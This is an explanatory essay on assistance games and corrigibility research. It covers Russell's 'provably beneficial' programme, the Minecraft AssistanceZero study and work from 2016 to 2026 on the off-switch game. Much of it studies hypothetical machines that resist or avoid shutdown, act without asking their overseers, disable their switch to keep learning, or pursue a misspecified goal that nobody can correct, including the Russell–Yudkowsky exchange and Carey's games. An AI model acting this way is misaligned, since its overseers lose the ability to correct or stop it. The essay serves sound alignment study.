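Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ, the error in the inferred weights, and the error in the behaviour those weights predicted (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). The robot also lost the least reward when it assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator. If it assumed perfect choices, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the person could not show which one was hers.

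### What "provably beneficial" assumes

The paper ends with a hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Russell turned that hope into a research programme. His three principles for it, given in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. He says this uncertainty is crucial to building AI that is "provably beneficial" at any level of intelligence.

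The theorem behind this phrase is more modest. As Russell states it, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, under certain assumptions about the support and bias of the robot's prior. The prior is the set of probabilities the robot initially assigns to reward functions. Its support is the set of reward functions with nonzero probability, and its bias is any systematic error in the probabilities. Russell credits the result to the 2016 paper, but that paper's three numbered theorems are about planning and teaching.

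The basic argument is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the robot is able to do nothing. One possible pair of policies has the human act as she would alone while the robot stands still, and this pair earns what she would have earned without a robot. The best pair can't earn less than that on average, so adding the robot does no harm on average. For this to apply to a real machine, several things have to be true:

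- The human's θ comes from the distribution that the robot uses, so the truth is among its possibilities and has about the right probability.
- She plays her half of the solution, or the robot has an accurate model of what she does instead.
- The robot finds the solution, or at least one no worse than standing still.
- An average over the people the robot might meet is what matters.

The last condition is easy to miss. Suppose a robot can rearrange a kitchen before its owner comes home. Nine owners in ten would gain 2 from this and the tenth would lose 10, so the average gain is 0.8 and the robot goes ahead, even though one owner in ten will be furious. If three in ten actually dislike it, the average is a loss of 1.6, but a robot whose prior is still one in ten goes ahead anyway. And if the robot's set of possible owners includes nobody who dislikes the change, the robot won't learn this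 from complaints, which is the problem of misspecification again.

Russell acknowledges much of this, and lists changing preferences, evil preferences and conflicts between people as unsolved. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that "under certain assumptions" one can prove people will be happy with the result, and that assistance games were some distance from replacing ChatGPT. He still wanted formal mathematical guarantees and systems built so that, if researchers do the job right, "we don't have to do any testing". He compared the companies' approach to breeding ever larger birds to carry airline passengers.

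This is a theory-first position, and a stricter one than MIRI's, which held that extensive testing was essential though insufficient. The defenders of value learning therefore can't be described as the side that preferred experiments. Assistance games even partly meet MIRI's test of whether one could write the program for an arbitrarily large computer, since one could do so given Θ, P₀ and a human who plays her part. The disagreement was about those inputs. The 2016 definition assumes a human who knows her own θ and acts optimally on it, which sets aside the problem of human error that Christiano had called "the main affair". There was a separate argument about whether uncertainty about θ would at least make a machine accept being switched off.

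### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and co-authors suggested that a robot might get a better prior from the reward function its designer writes, using a method they called inverse reward design. Designers usually write a reward function with particular surroundings in mind, so the robot should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. The robot assumes a version of the noisy-choice rule, in which the designer is more likely to write a function if, in those surroundings, it leads to behaviour that is good by the designer's true standard.

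In the householder's old home from the previous section, a reward for a clean floor and a reward for dirt in the bin produced the same behaviour, so a designer might have written either. In the new house, a robot that gives the two goals equal weight and maximises the average still uses the rug. It uses the bin if it is also cautious and chooses the action with the better worst case, because using the rug might be worth nothing to the householder. The method doesn't help with goals that nobody listed as possibilities.

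### Making the game solvable

A guarantee about robots that solve the game is of little use if no robot can solve it. In the 2016 reduction, the coordinator must pick a rule for what the human does under every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task to show how fast the number of rules grows. A human and a robot prepare ingredients, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, including doing nothing. With six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules for the human, and the coordinator must combine each with one of the robot's three actions, which gives 2,187 options at every step.

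Almost all of these options are unnecessary. A planner works backwards from the end of the game, using the Bellman update to calculate the value of acting now from the values of what can follow. By the time it reaches the human's action, it has already computed how the robot would respond. The human knows θ, so for each recipe the planner can compute which action would serve her best and discard the rest, leaving only the robot's three actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that this method reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

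With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified method took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the modified method solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. The change also removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. Researchers still have to choose a human model, but it can be any model in which the probability of an action depends on its value, including the noisy-choice rule.

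In the solutions, the simulated human acted in ways that showed the robot which dish to make. Soup and a sandwich both need bread and meat, but only soup needs tomatoes. A human who wanted soup started with tomatoes. One who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn, and the robot inferred that the human wanted a sandwich, since someone who wanted soup would have picked tomatoes. The pair made the right dish every time, whereas a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

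The advantage shrank when the human didn't teach. In a game with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time with a human who taught, about 70% with a rational human who didn't, and about 40% with one who didn't teach and also made mistakes. A pilot study suggested that real people do teach, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Games with a handful of recipes are much simpler than anything a person would want help with. Many researchers thought larger ones were too hard to solve, and Rohin Shah, who had written with Russell in favour of assistance, explained why he didn't work on them. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, set out to show that a computer could solve a large game.

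The benchmark uses the building game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block or break one, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. The person sees a target house, but the assistant doesn't. An action that brings the grid closer to the target earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible targets, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The targets come from houses that people had built, with separate sets for training and testing.

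The team first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO could easily build a house it was shown, but it failed when the house was hidden. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the target with 200 block actions, and the standard PPO assistant contributed nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the assistant learns to build almost nothing because most early guesses are wrong and lose points. They tried several repairs, and the best combination raised the assistant's share to 7%. One repair rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. In a footnote, they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks. The theory was of practical use here because it revealed the risk in a fix that improved the score.

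Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. Such a search needs to know what will happen next and what it is worth, and an assistant knows neither, because both depend on the person's goal. A neural network therefore produces four estimates from the history of play:

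1. which assistant actions look promising;
2. how much reward to expect from here on;
3. how likely each block type is at each location in the target;
4. what the person will do next.

The search tries an assistant action, uses the fourth estimate to sample a likely human response, scores the result with the third, and continues from there. After a batch of games, training adjusts the estimates to better match the actions the search favoured, the rewards that followed, the true house, and what the simulated person did. An extra term keeps the house predictions from drifting towards the most recent houses.

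The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the target. Together, the assistant and the simulated person completed 80% of it, and the simulated person needed only 158 block actions. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the gain over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

All of this used one simulated person. The team then compared eight human models. Two assumed that people pursue the reward almost optimally, and one of these approximated the noisy-choice rule. Three imitated recordings of five people, 18 games in all, and three combined imitation with planning. The table compares the two reward-based models with the imitation and combined models that were trained on all 18 recordings. A lower prediction error means a closer match to what people did when they built alone.

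| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assistants trained with the first two models did worst when paired with the other simulated people, and those trained with imitation and planning did best. These results cover only one task and one way of implementing noisy choice. Still, by collecting data and comparing alternatives, the team found that the model most of the theory relied on described people building houses poorly.

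They then compared assistance games with two other ways of training an assistant. The first trained it to continue what a builder was doing, as code-completion tools do. The second started from that model and trained it to imitate a human expert assistant, which corresponds to the supervised stage before preference fine-tuning. The best simulated person needed 245 block actions alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. But the imitating assistant had only nine recorded games to learn from, and the paper has no full RLHF baseline. The team found RLHF hard to apply because people can't easily say whether a single step left is better than a single step up. The result therefore supports assistance games as a workable method but doesn't show that they beat preference fine-tuning.

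Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They weren't told which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a 5-point scale, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

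The experimenters gave the participants a goal and displayed it as a transparent blueprint. Training also depended on a program that could read the true house and score every block against it. No such specification exists for what a person wants in general, and the study doesn't address how to do without one.

### Language models and new proofs, 2025–2026

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed using a collection of written task descriptions instead, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant had completed the task. They expected this to give the assistant less reason to deceive. Fooling the user wouldn't fool the judge, but the assistant would be only as trustworthy as the judge.

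*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds a conversational assistance game with similar parts but without new training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. The assistant simulates the answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

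Suppose the householder tells her robot to clear up the dirt, and the robot assigns a 70% probability to her meaning the bin and 30% to the compost heap. The right place is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her subtracts 1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 9, so the robot asks. If it is 95% certain, acting is worth 9.5, so it acts without asking. If she can correct a mistake afterwards for a loss of 1 point, then even at 70% certainty acting is worth 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, which is more than asking.

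On a household planning benchmark, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification the more they reasoned. The users were also language models, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different user model from the one in the test. The method looks only one step ahead because exact planning is intractable, so it keeps the theory's structure but not its guarantee.

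*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains a coding assistant to increase what the user can do next, without inferring the user's goals. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

Work on proofs has also continued. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) use an example to show how a robot can become impossible to correct if it assumes people act as if they were alone. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go equally well at the side or on top for the second. The robot initially gives the first shape a probability of ¼. The person wants that shape and puts her block at the side, but the probability rises only to 0.4, because someone who wanted the second shape would have done the same half the time.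 The robot therefore completes the second shape. Putting the block on top, her only other move, would have made the robot even more confident that she wanted the second shape.

When the person uses the side, a robot that expects to be taught correctly infers that they want the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have chosen the top to make that clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution for games in which each goal can have its own action that identifies it, though they still regard the general problem as intractable. The robot can also be wrong if the person isn't teaching, since someone who wants the second shape but carelessly uses the side will get the first.

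Russell, a co-author of the Minecraft study, also co-wrote *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which contains no experiment with people. It studies a human and an assistant who play many short rounds, with preferences that may change between rounds. It compares their total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. Over T rounds, their total falls short of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark by an amount that grows no faster than roughly T^¾, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

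Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe these as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, ten years after the original definition. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm and the sequence of her preferences is fixed before play begins. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which the robot in the 2016 game could not use.

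## Whether a machine unsure of our goals would let itself be switched off, 2016–2025

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal gives a capable machine some reason to keep people away from its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down, even when its goals are wrong.

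In 2015, Soares and co-authors tried to make a machine with a fixed goal corrigible by adjusting the goal so that the machine would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, this made it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead tried an assistance game in which the robot treats the person's use of its off switch as evidence about what she wants.

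### Why the robot would wait

Suppose the householder has a stack of old papers in the hall, and her robot is considering recycling them. Call the value of this to her U. The robot has three options:

- It can recycle the papers at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. This is worth U.
- It can tell her the plan and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
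- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of U given what the robot believes. If the human knows U and is perfectly rational, she allows the plan when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, which on average is E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

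E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her. The robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the woman's papers are rubbish, in which case recycling them is worth 10 to her. Otherwise, she is saving them to light the stove, and recycling them is worth −20.

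| Option | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Even when the robot is 99% sure the papers are rubbish, waiting is worth slightly more than acting at once (9.9 against 9.7).

The result depends on her decision being connected to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what the papers were worth, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when shutdown is random in this way, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

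### Mistakes at the switch

Now suppose the householder makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is above zero as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. If she errs more often than that, the robot switches itself off, because acting at once is still worth −2. A more confident robot stops waiting for her at a lower error rate, and what it does instead is more worrying. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting at once is worth 9.7, so it recycles them without asking once she errs more than about 2% of the time.

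Sometimes ignoring the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that the advantage of waiting over the next-best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

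Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she is more likely to allow better plans.

Greater uncertainty raises Δ, the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off, but designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the model, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

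*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumptions of a normal distribution and a particular form of human error. It proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and however the person errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that, in several models of limited human rationality, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

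*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to make a machine act without asking. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since she would approve nine times out of ten and the bookings she approved would be worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once ε passes about 1.2%. Russell's original version of the example used a range from −40 to 60, where asking remains worthwhile until ε reaches about 31%.

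A misleading answer could be a "yes" that Rob misheard, or a lie Alice tells Rob or herself. Rob still loses nothing by hearing her answer if it can overrule her, but by deferring it gives up that option. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening to Alice and then booking anyway is worth exactly 40.

Even the value of listening to humans depends on assumptions about the machine. In 1967 I. J. Good published a theorem that free information never makes decisions worse on average for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Neth argues that a real machine should not be certain of this, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also prefer to avoid information, because the evidence might mislead it.

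He concludes that "provably beneficial" AI faces a dilemma, because strong assumptions give interesting guarantees that may not cover real machines, while weaker assumptions cover more machines but prove little. He has proved that if the robot isn't certain of learning the human's true preferences, some starting beliefs will lead it not to defer. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that real machines won't defer, but this rests on his judgement of how often people send misleading signals, and he offers no measurements. His point about the game's purpose is harder to answer. The game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down the right goal, but if deference depends on the robot's starting beliefs, they have to get those right instead, which may be just as difficult.

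### When the robot knows things the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) but still treated the person as perfectly rational.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

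| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, she can follow the same policy and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. Under the best pair, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

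Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait for her decision less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if she knows only the first digit of the version number, but if she knows the full number, it runs one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her one more message can also make it wait less. It can always wait, at no loss, if she knows everything it knows or if it can tell her everything it has observed.

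In the file-deletion games, the person gains on average when the assistant bypasses her, so its behaviour is not sinister. But if she sees a real assistant skip the off switch, she may not be able to tell whether it is acting on good private information or malfunctioning.

### Learning without asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. MIRI later developed this into an objection it calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine unsure of its goal defers because it expects to learn from people, so it loses that reason to defer once it expects to learn nothing more.

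Suppose the household robot can learn U by watching the householder while keeping control, but watching reduces the value of the outcome by c. The robot then recycles the papers only if they are rubbish, so watching is worth 6 − c. If she never errs, waiting is worth 6, and the robot has no reason to prefer watching. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 4.6, and the robot does better by watching whenever c is below 1.4.

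The robot may have a reason to avoid the switch even if she never makes a mistake, because it can't do anything else for her once it is off. Suppose the robot could stack the papers by the stove, which is worth 5 if she is saving them. Watching and then choosing is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − c = 8 − c, which is more than waiting is worth whenever c is below 2.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, studied a game of 100 rounds in which a robot makes proposals and a person can tell it to shut down. If she does so after the first proposal, the robot learns that the proposal was bad. But it has 99 rounds left to find a better one, so it stays on. They propose letting the person answer "wait" as well, so that an order to shut down means she sees nothing worth doing.

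They also noted that a robot is nearly useless if it checks with its owner before picking up every mug, so the best policy will sometimes act without asking. In their examples, a robot that disobeys usually pauses or does something cautious, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected. They took this as a sign that corrigibility might fail gracefully.

So far, the robot's independence has not hurt the householder. If watching reduces the payoff by less than 1.4, she does better with a robot that watches than with one that obeys her mistakes. Shah defended this kind of machine, writing that if a toddler angrily wished its parents were dead, parents who wanted what was best for the toddler wouldn't comply. He also expected a machine that considered the right possibilities to be patient. If it had a billion years ahead of it, it would be worth spending a thousand to learn one more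 fact, provided this gave it a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. But he acknowledged that the safety margin might be narrow if the model of the human was slightly wrong.

### A goal the robot never considered

Now suppose the stack contains letters from the householder's late mother. She never rereads them, but losing them would leave her 50 worse off. The robot still considers only two possibilities, that the papers are rubbish or that she is saving them for the stove.

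At first, this may do no harm. Suppose the robot proposes recycling the papers and she reaches for the switch. If the robot assumes that she errs 10% of the time, its estimate of the probability that she is saving them for the stove rises from 40% to about 86%. It then lets her switch it off, although it is wrong about her reason.

Suppose instead that the robot first learns that she has replaced the stove with radiators. Only one possibility is left, so the robot calculates that recycling is worth exactly 10, while waiting for an answer that is wrong one time in ten is worth 9. It therefore recycles the letters, and if she runs for the switch, it can only interpret this as a mistake, however many times she tries.

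MIRI also argues that a robot that can predict it will reach this point has a reason to protect itself from being switched off even before it has finished learning.

A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post thought misspecification of this kind mattered more than human irrationality, which a robot can allow for if it knows exactly how people are irrational. Someone who replied, apparently one of the post's authors, agreed that the problem was severe and doubted that anyone could eliminate it.

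*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper MIRI supported, had already presented several small games built around this kind of error. In the first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ. She recommends an action, but the robot can ignore her.

In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot always takes the risky action. In 5% of cases, the fault coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she recommends.

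Carey then added a shutdown button and tried to make it work:

| Version of the game | Behaviour of the faulty robot | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| A hard-coded rule makes the robot obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The robot must obey, but can avoid the situation in which the button works | Avoids it | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a working robot also does | 0 |
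| As above, with a reward equal to what the robot gives up by shutting down | Shuts down if avoiding the button has a small cost, and avoids it if doing so brings a small gain | 0.9 or negative |

The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to these games because it requires the robot to have the right probabilities for θ, given its evidence. The faulty robot misreads the evidence, and more evidence will not correct it.

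By 2017, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others had proposed a test for wrong models. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how well it predicts the person's orders. If it predicts them badly, it keeps obeying. Carey replied with the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, so its predictions seem perfect. When the trial ends, it performs the bad action.

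These games prove that such failures can happen, but not that they are common, since Carey chose both the 10% error rate and the loss of 50. More generally, he complained that people want a shutdown button for when other safeguards have failed, yet this button works only if much of the rest of the system is free of serious errors. He wanted a small module that engineers could verify separately, and a machine with no reason to remove or avoid it. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

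### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

In October 2022, Scott Alexander published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander began with a machine that assigns equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch.

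CHAI argues that the machine should let the programmer switch it off, because people know what they want and will probably do better, judged by the correct theory, than a machine that has to guess. MIRI replies that the machine has a "sixth option", to refuse, keep gathering information, and then pursue whatever goal it settles on. In Alexander's comic version, the machine asks people for their favourite colour, kills them all, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

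Russell first objected to the claim that nobody knew how to make AI systems play assistance games. He thought this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and pointed out that AlphaZero and similar programs still use old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky conceded that researchers can train powerful systems to pursue simple goals in sharply defined artificial environments. But he said they did not know how to make such a system pursue actual paperclips in the outside world rather than some function of a webcam image.

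Russell also denied that learning values merely moves the problem from getting the values right to getting the learning rule right. He compared it to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that this helps with shutdown. He argued that a machine with a perfect rule would do what people want but still wouldn't let them turn it off, and that one with a flawed rule would learn the wrong goal and resist shutdown in the same way.

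Russell and Yudkowsky then argued about the off-switch result itself. Russell described a machine that starts with weak assumptions and narrows them gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously as it does so. He treated MIRI's sixth option as just another plan, "do nothing, keep observing". He saw no problem with this plan if it was certain to be harmless, and if it might do harm, the machine would have a reason to ask about it too. Yudkowsky replied that the machine stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He added that it can foresee that moment and defend itself in advance.

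Russell's point is correct under the theorem's assumptions. U can be the value of any plan, including staying on to watch, and a machine loses nothing by submitting that plan to a person who never errs. If she errs, the machine may do better by not asking, as in the example of the papers. Once the machine is certain what she will decide, the theorem shows only that it will be indifferent between asking and acting.

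Russell said that MIRI's example worked only because someone had given the machine a prior in which people certainly want paperclips of one of three colours. If the machine's goal were slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky thought that every learning rule anyone knew how to state would end up far from human values, so that maximising its result would destroy everything people value. A correct rule might exist, but if its programmers left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it later.

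Russell's 0.1% is a loss of value, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about errors in the description of what people want. The worst-case results on human models don't show how often a small error of that kind would lead to a large loss of value.

Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, who both knew far more about the subject than he did. He thought Russell's argument made sense unless the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct, in which case Yudkowsky's did.

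Lawrence Chan, a PhD student at CHAI with Russell among his advisers, responded to the exchange and broadly agreed with MIRI. He doubted that researchers would find good ways to handle explicit probabilities over complicated goals before they built very capable AI. He also thought assistance games left little margin for error, because they fail when the prior or the learning rule is wrong, and that is exactly when people need the machine to shut down. In his view, uncertainty about values explained why people want corrigible machines but was not an algorithm to implement.

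Chan wrote that another student had informally surveyed CHAI's graduate students and found two-thirds closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Russell's. He didn't say how many had answered, so the exact proportion means little. Still, the result makes it hard to describe this as a dispute between two institutions. Chan thought the two sides were partly talking past each other, and blamed "research taste differences", different basic concepts, and different beliefs about progress in deep learning. Those beliefs about deep learning are forecasts that could turn out right or wrong regardless of research taste.

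### What the proofs leave open

Most of the technical claims in this argument have proofs. The claims about real machines do not.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Waiting is never worse if the person is rational and fully informed, and asking is free | Theorem |
| Human mistakes, private information or other ways of learning can remove the reason to wait | Proved by example |
| A machine that has excluded the true goal can resist correction indefinitely | Proved by example |
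| Every prior anyone can now write would lead to disaster | Yudkowsky's belief |
| Designers can make the prior broad enough for the remaining errors to be tolerable | Russell's belief |

The last two claims can't both be right, and neither man supported his with measurements. Both reasoned from idealised models, and neither proposed to settle the question by building something. Their disagreement here was mainly about how far a learned goal would be from the intended one, and only secondarily about how to do research. The Minecraft assistant that removed extra blocks after a person broke a few of them gives limited evidence. Its predictions could represent any house in the grid, so it never faced a goal it couldn't represent.

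Other researchers have tried to get corrigibility without relying on uncertainty. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wide class of agents. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get them to press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other, and a patient agent will accept losses to act on it. To avoid this behaviour, designers need a machine that violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that a useful machine could clearly violate in a way that would clearly help.

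*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine five objectives in strict order of priority. The reward for doing the task ranks last, below deference to people, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness and avoiding large side effects. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, with guarantees that extend to many steps and partial information. The machine defers because of the ranking, so it does not have to be unsure of its task. Designers still have to specify the higher-ranked objectives correctly and get a real machine to follow them.

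*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems usually behave as if their goals were already settled, so the original argument for deference would seldom apply to them. It also describes Christiano's rival suggestion that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance. The conjecture can hold only if the effect of such training does not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

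## The open argument over research method, 2015–2022

MIRI and its critics were arguing about how to do this research before anyone had defined an assistance game. In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called a meeting with Yudkowsky and others because he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt kept agreeing that MIRI had a bad strategy, though he admitted he didn't really know what it was. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, Yudkowsky answered that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI would have to, starting by gathering people who could map "all the theoretical problems" ahead.

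### Toy problems or the ideal case

Two years later, the same disagreement reached value learning. On LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers wrote, Jacob Cannell had recommended inverse reinforcement learning as a far more robust way to give a machine human goals than writing them down. Wei Dai, a programmer who had long written about AI safety, repeated a published criticism that the existing methods assumed an unchanging environment that the machine could observe completely, and a person who acted almost optimally. But Dai wondered whether it was so bad to solve a very simplified problem first and then relax the assumptions.

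Cannell replied that this is how machine learning normally succeeds. Researchers began with MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, and moved on to larger sets of photographs. The systems that do well on the large sets descend from techniques that worked on the digits decades earlier. He said MIRI worked in the opposite direction, trying to solve the full problem for a computer of unlimited power and planning to look for approximations afterwards. His example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes. No real computer could run it. A search for AIXI returned one result on a popular machine-learning discussion board and 634 on LessWrong, which Cannell took to mean that practitioners had found little use for it.

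Dai thought MIRI started from the ideal case because that seemed the best route to a theoretical guarantee. Without a guarantee, Dai argued, nobody could be confident about a machine that generates strategies far outside anything in its training and testing. Dai also thought this approach might slow progress towards useful products, which would explain why mainstream researchers took little interest.

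Cannell doubted that such guarantees were possible for general AI, even in principle. He thought formal mathematics becomes less useful as its subject becomes more complex. Engineers may have something like a guarantee for a bridge, but they have less of one for an aeroplane or a city, and they rely on simulation for complex systems. He also thought AI did not have to be perfect, just as a self-driving car only has to drive better than people do.

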